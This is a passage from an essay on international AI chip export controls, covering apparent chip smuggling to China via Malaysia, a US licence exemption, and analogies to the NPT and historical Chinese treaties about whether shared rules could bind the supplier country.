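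Friendly countries can find it difficult to enforce another country's controls, as in Southeast Asia. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling may plausibly explain the gap, although customs offices also classify goods differently.

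Washington responded with the licence requirement of November 2026, which, according to Morrison Foerster, exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sale. An American company in Johor can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian company there. The exemption makes sense if BIS trusts American companies more, but it penalises honest Malaysian firms for what smugglers did and gives them less reason to think that good conduct will help.

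### Conditions, rank and rules for the supplier

Even a buyer who could meet the conditions might refuse them because accepting would look like submission. A chanyu rejected the Han's terms rather than send his heir as a hostage. Zhao Tuo gave up the title of emperor in his letters to the Han but kept it at home. When the three chip bills moved towards the defence act in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing had economic reasons to object to the bills, but it would find American inspectors in Chinese laboratories even harder to accept.

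Belfield expects this objection from friendlier countries as well. Critics of the NPT say it unfairly divides the world into states that are allowed nuclear weapons and states that are not. He thinks the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent a similar division over chips.

The best reply is that shared rules could bind the supplier too. In O'Keefe's proposal, the United States would regulate its own developers, and international experts and other members would check whether it did. He also suggests procedures to restrain "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". The Chinese government could more easily defend inspections in China if American developers were inspected too. The Song and the Liao accepted limits on their border defences in 1005 partly because each made the same promise and recognised the other's ruler as an emperor.

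The NPT also gives reason for doubt. Its five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and more than fifty years later all five still have nuclear weapons. American companies might resist inspections as well. Belfield recalls that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention, because it feared losing trade secrets.

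Expulsion from a chip agreement could hurt even the United States, which designs the best chips, because Nvidia needs Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory and machines from the Netherlands and Japan. If Washington broke the common rules, those governments could refuse to help enforce controls or, in an extreme case, withhold supplies. They would lose a great deal by doing so, and most rely on the United States for their defence. China could retaliate with its controls on rare earths, as it did in 2025, but an agreement that relied on that threat would be closer to a truce than to shared rules.
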